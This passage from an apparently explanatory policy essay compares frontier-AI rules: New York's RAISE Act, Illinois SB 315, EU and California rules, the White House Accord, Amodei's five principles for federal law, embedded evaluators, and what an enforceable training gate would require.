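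New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, or at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have set the limit on risk for release, although the courts would have had to decide how much risk was "unreasonable". The ban does not appear to be in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed after negotiating changes. Amodei, whose company supported the law, describes it as transparency legislation.

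Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) highlights its main addition, annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028. An auditor could tell the public whether a company had followed its own framework, even if the framework set a loose limit.

| Rule | Must the developer state a tolerance? | Who sets it? | When does it apply? | Can anyone block the model? |
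|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It must state what risk is acceptable, but not as a number | The developer | During development, with a full assessment before release | The Commission can recall a released model; its power over training is doubtful |
| California SB 53 | It must explain its capability thresholds, but need not give a level of risk | The developer | Mainly at release and during extensive internal use | No, but the state can seek fines |
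| New York RAISE Act | It must publish a framework, apparently without a required level of risk | The developer | Mainly at release | Apparently not, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | The developer | Mainly at release, with yearly audits from 2028 | Apparently not |

### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

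- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This would improve the checking, because an outside auditor who looked at a company's controls during training might find weak security in time to fix it. But none of the four layers requires a company to state a limit, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

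The signatories disagree about what should come next. The accord mentions that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the release of models with unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can with unsafe aircraft. A government agency or private organisations that it licenses would test the models. He thought that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

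By November he was asking for control over training as well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block releases and also internal training or use.
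- Every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access that employees have.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let the government block a model's training or release, but only if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei does not say how large a risk that is. Without a figure, companies would not know in advance which models the government would block, and officials would have a lot of freedom to decide. Legislators could fix this by setting a limit in the law or naming who must set one.

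Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks companies' incentives make liability insufficient on its own. Liability might also lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company against publishing a tolerance, because victims' lawyers would quote it in court if the company exceeded it and someone used the model in an attack.

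Any such law would be hard to enact. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with the Democrats.

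### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluation is the only one of Amodei's five principles that could let outsiders see training plans without a new law. In September, he committed Anthropic to giving a team such as METR ongoing access, whatever other companies did. The evaluators are to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

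According to Amodei, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November. They could read the forecast for the next model before training and later compare it with the result, which a test before release does not allow.

Evaluators do not have the legal powers of a bank supervisor. An evaluator who thought Anthropic was about to train a model with inadequate security could object and perhaps tell the public, but could not order the company to wait. Evaluators also check a company against its own commitments, and Anthropic has not stated a numerical tolerance for them to use.

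### An international agreement

One country's rules on training can't stop a developer in another country. Stanton reports that, to address China, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights. The aim is to preserve the American lead while companies take more time over safety.

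Britain plans instead to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks would help someone enforce a limit, but the proposal does not include a common limit.

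### What an enforceable training gate would need

To enforce a training gate, an outside body would have to know about a training run before it starts, see the developer's forecast, and be able to order a delay.

**Notice** is already partly required. Officials can learn about a planned model through the EU's two-week rule, but the notice may arrive after training has begun. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government. Amodei's first principle would require an assessment when training begins, which would leave no time to review it unless the law also makes the company wait.

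The amount of computation that triggers a notice would strongly affect how many reviewers a regulator needs. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code expected its strictest rules to apply to between five and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10^25 operations. If reviewing one planned run took five people one month, a regulator would need 125 reviewers to handle 300 notices a year, but only 25 to handle 60.

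Some access to forecasts also exists. A developer that signs the EU's code has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest capability level its models have reached, and explain its assumptions. The AI Office receives the full text. Officials could use these estimates to see that a dangerous model was coming, but the estimates cover abilities rather than harm, and they need not describe a particular training run. Anthropic's evaluators might see more detailed forecasts, but only at Anthropic.

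Neither the EU nor any of the three states clearly has the power to delay training, and at the federal level that power has only been proposed.

In the ransomware example, suppose the developer puts the yearly chance of theft at 5%, so its plan passes the training gate. A regulator gets 60 days' notice and hires specialists to try to break in. They conclude that the chance is really 15%, which puts the plan just over the limit. A regulator with the power to delay training could make the developer fix its security before any weights existed, while one without that power could only send the developer a critical report.

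Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if the regulator doesn't finish its review in time. If developers can start training without approval after 60 days, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous plans through. If they have to wait for approval, an understaffed regulator could delay harmless models for months, and developers would have a strong reason to train them elsewhere. A possible compromise is to let most runs start after 60 days and require approval only when the developer's own forecast is close to the limit, although that would give developers another reason to keep their forecasts low.
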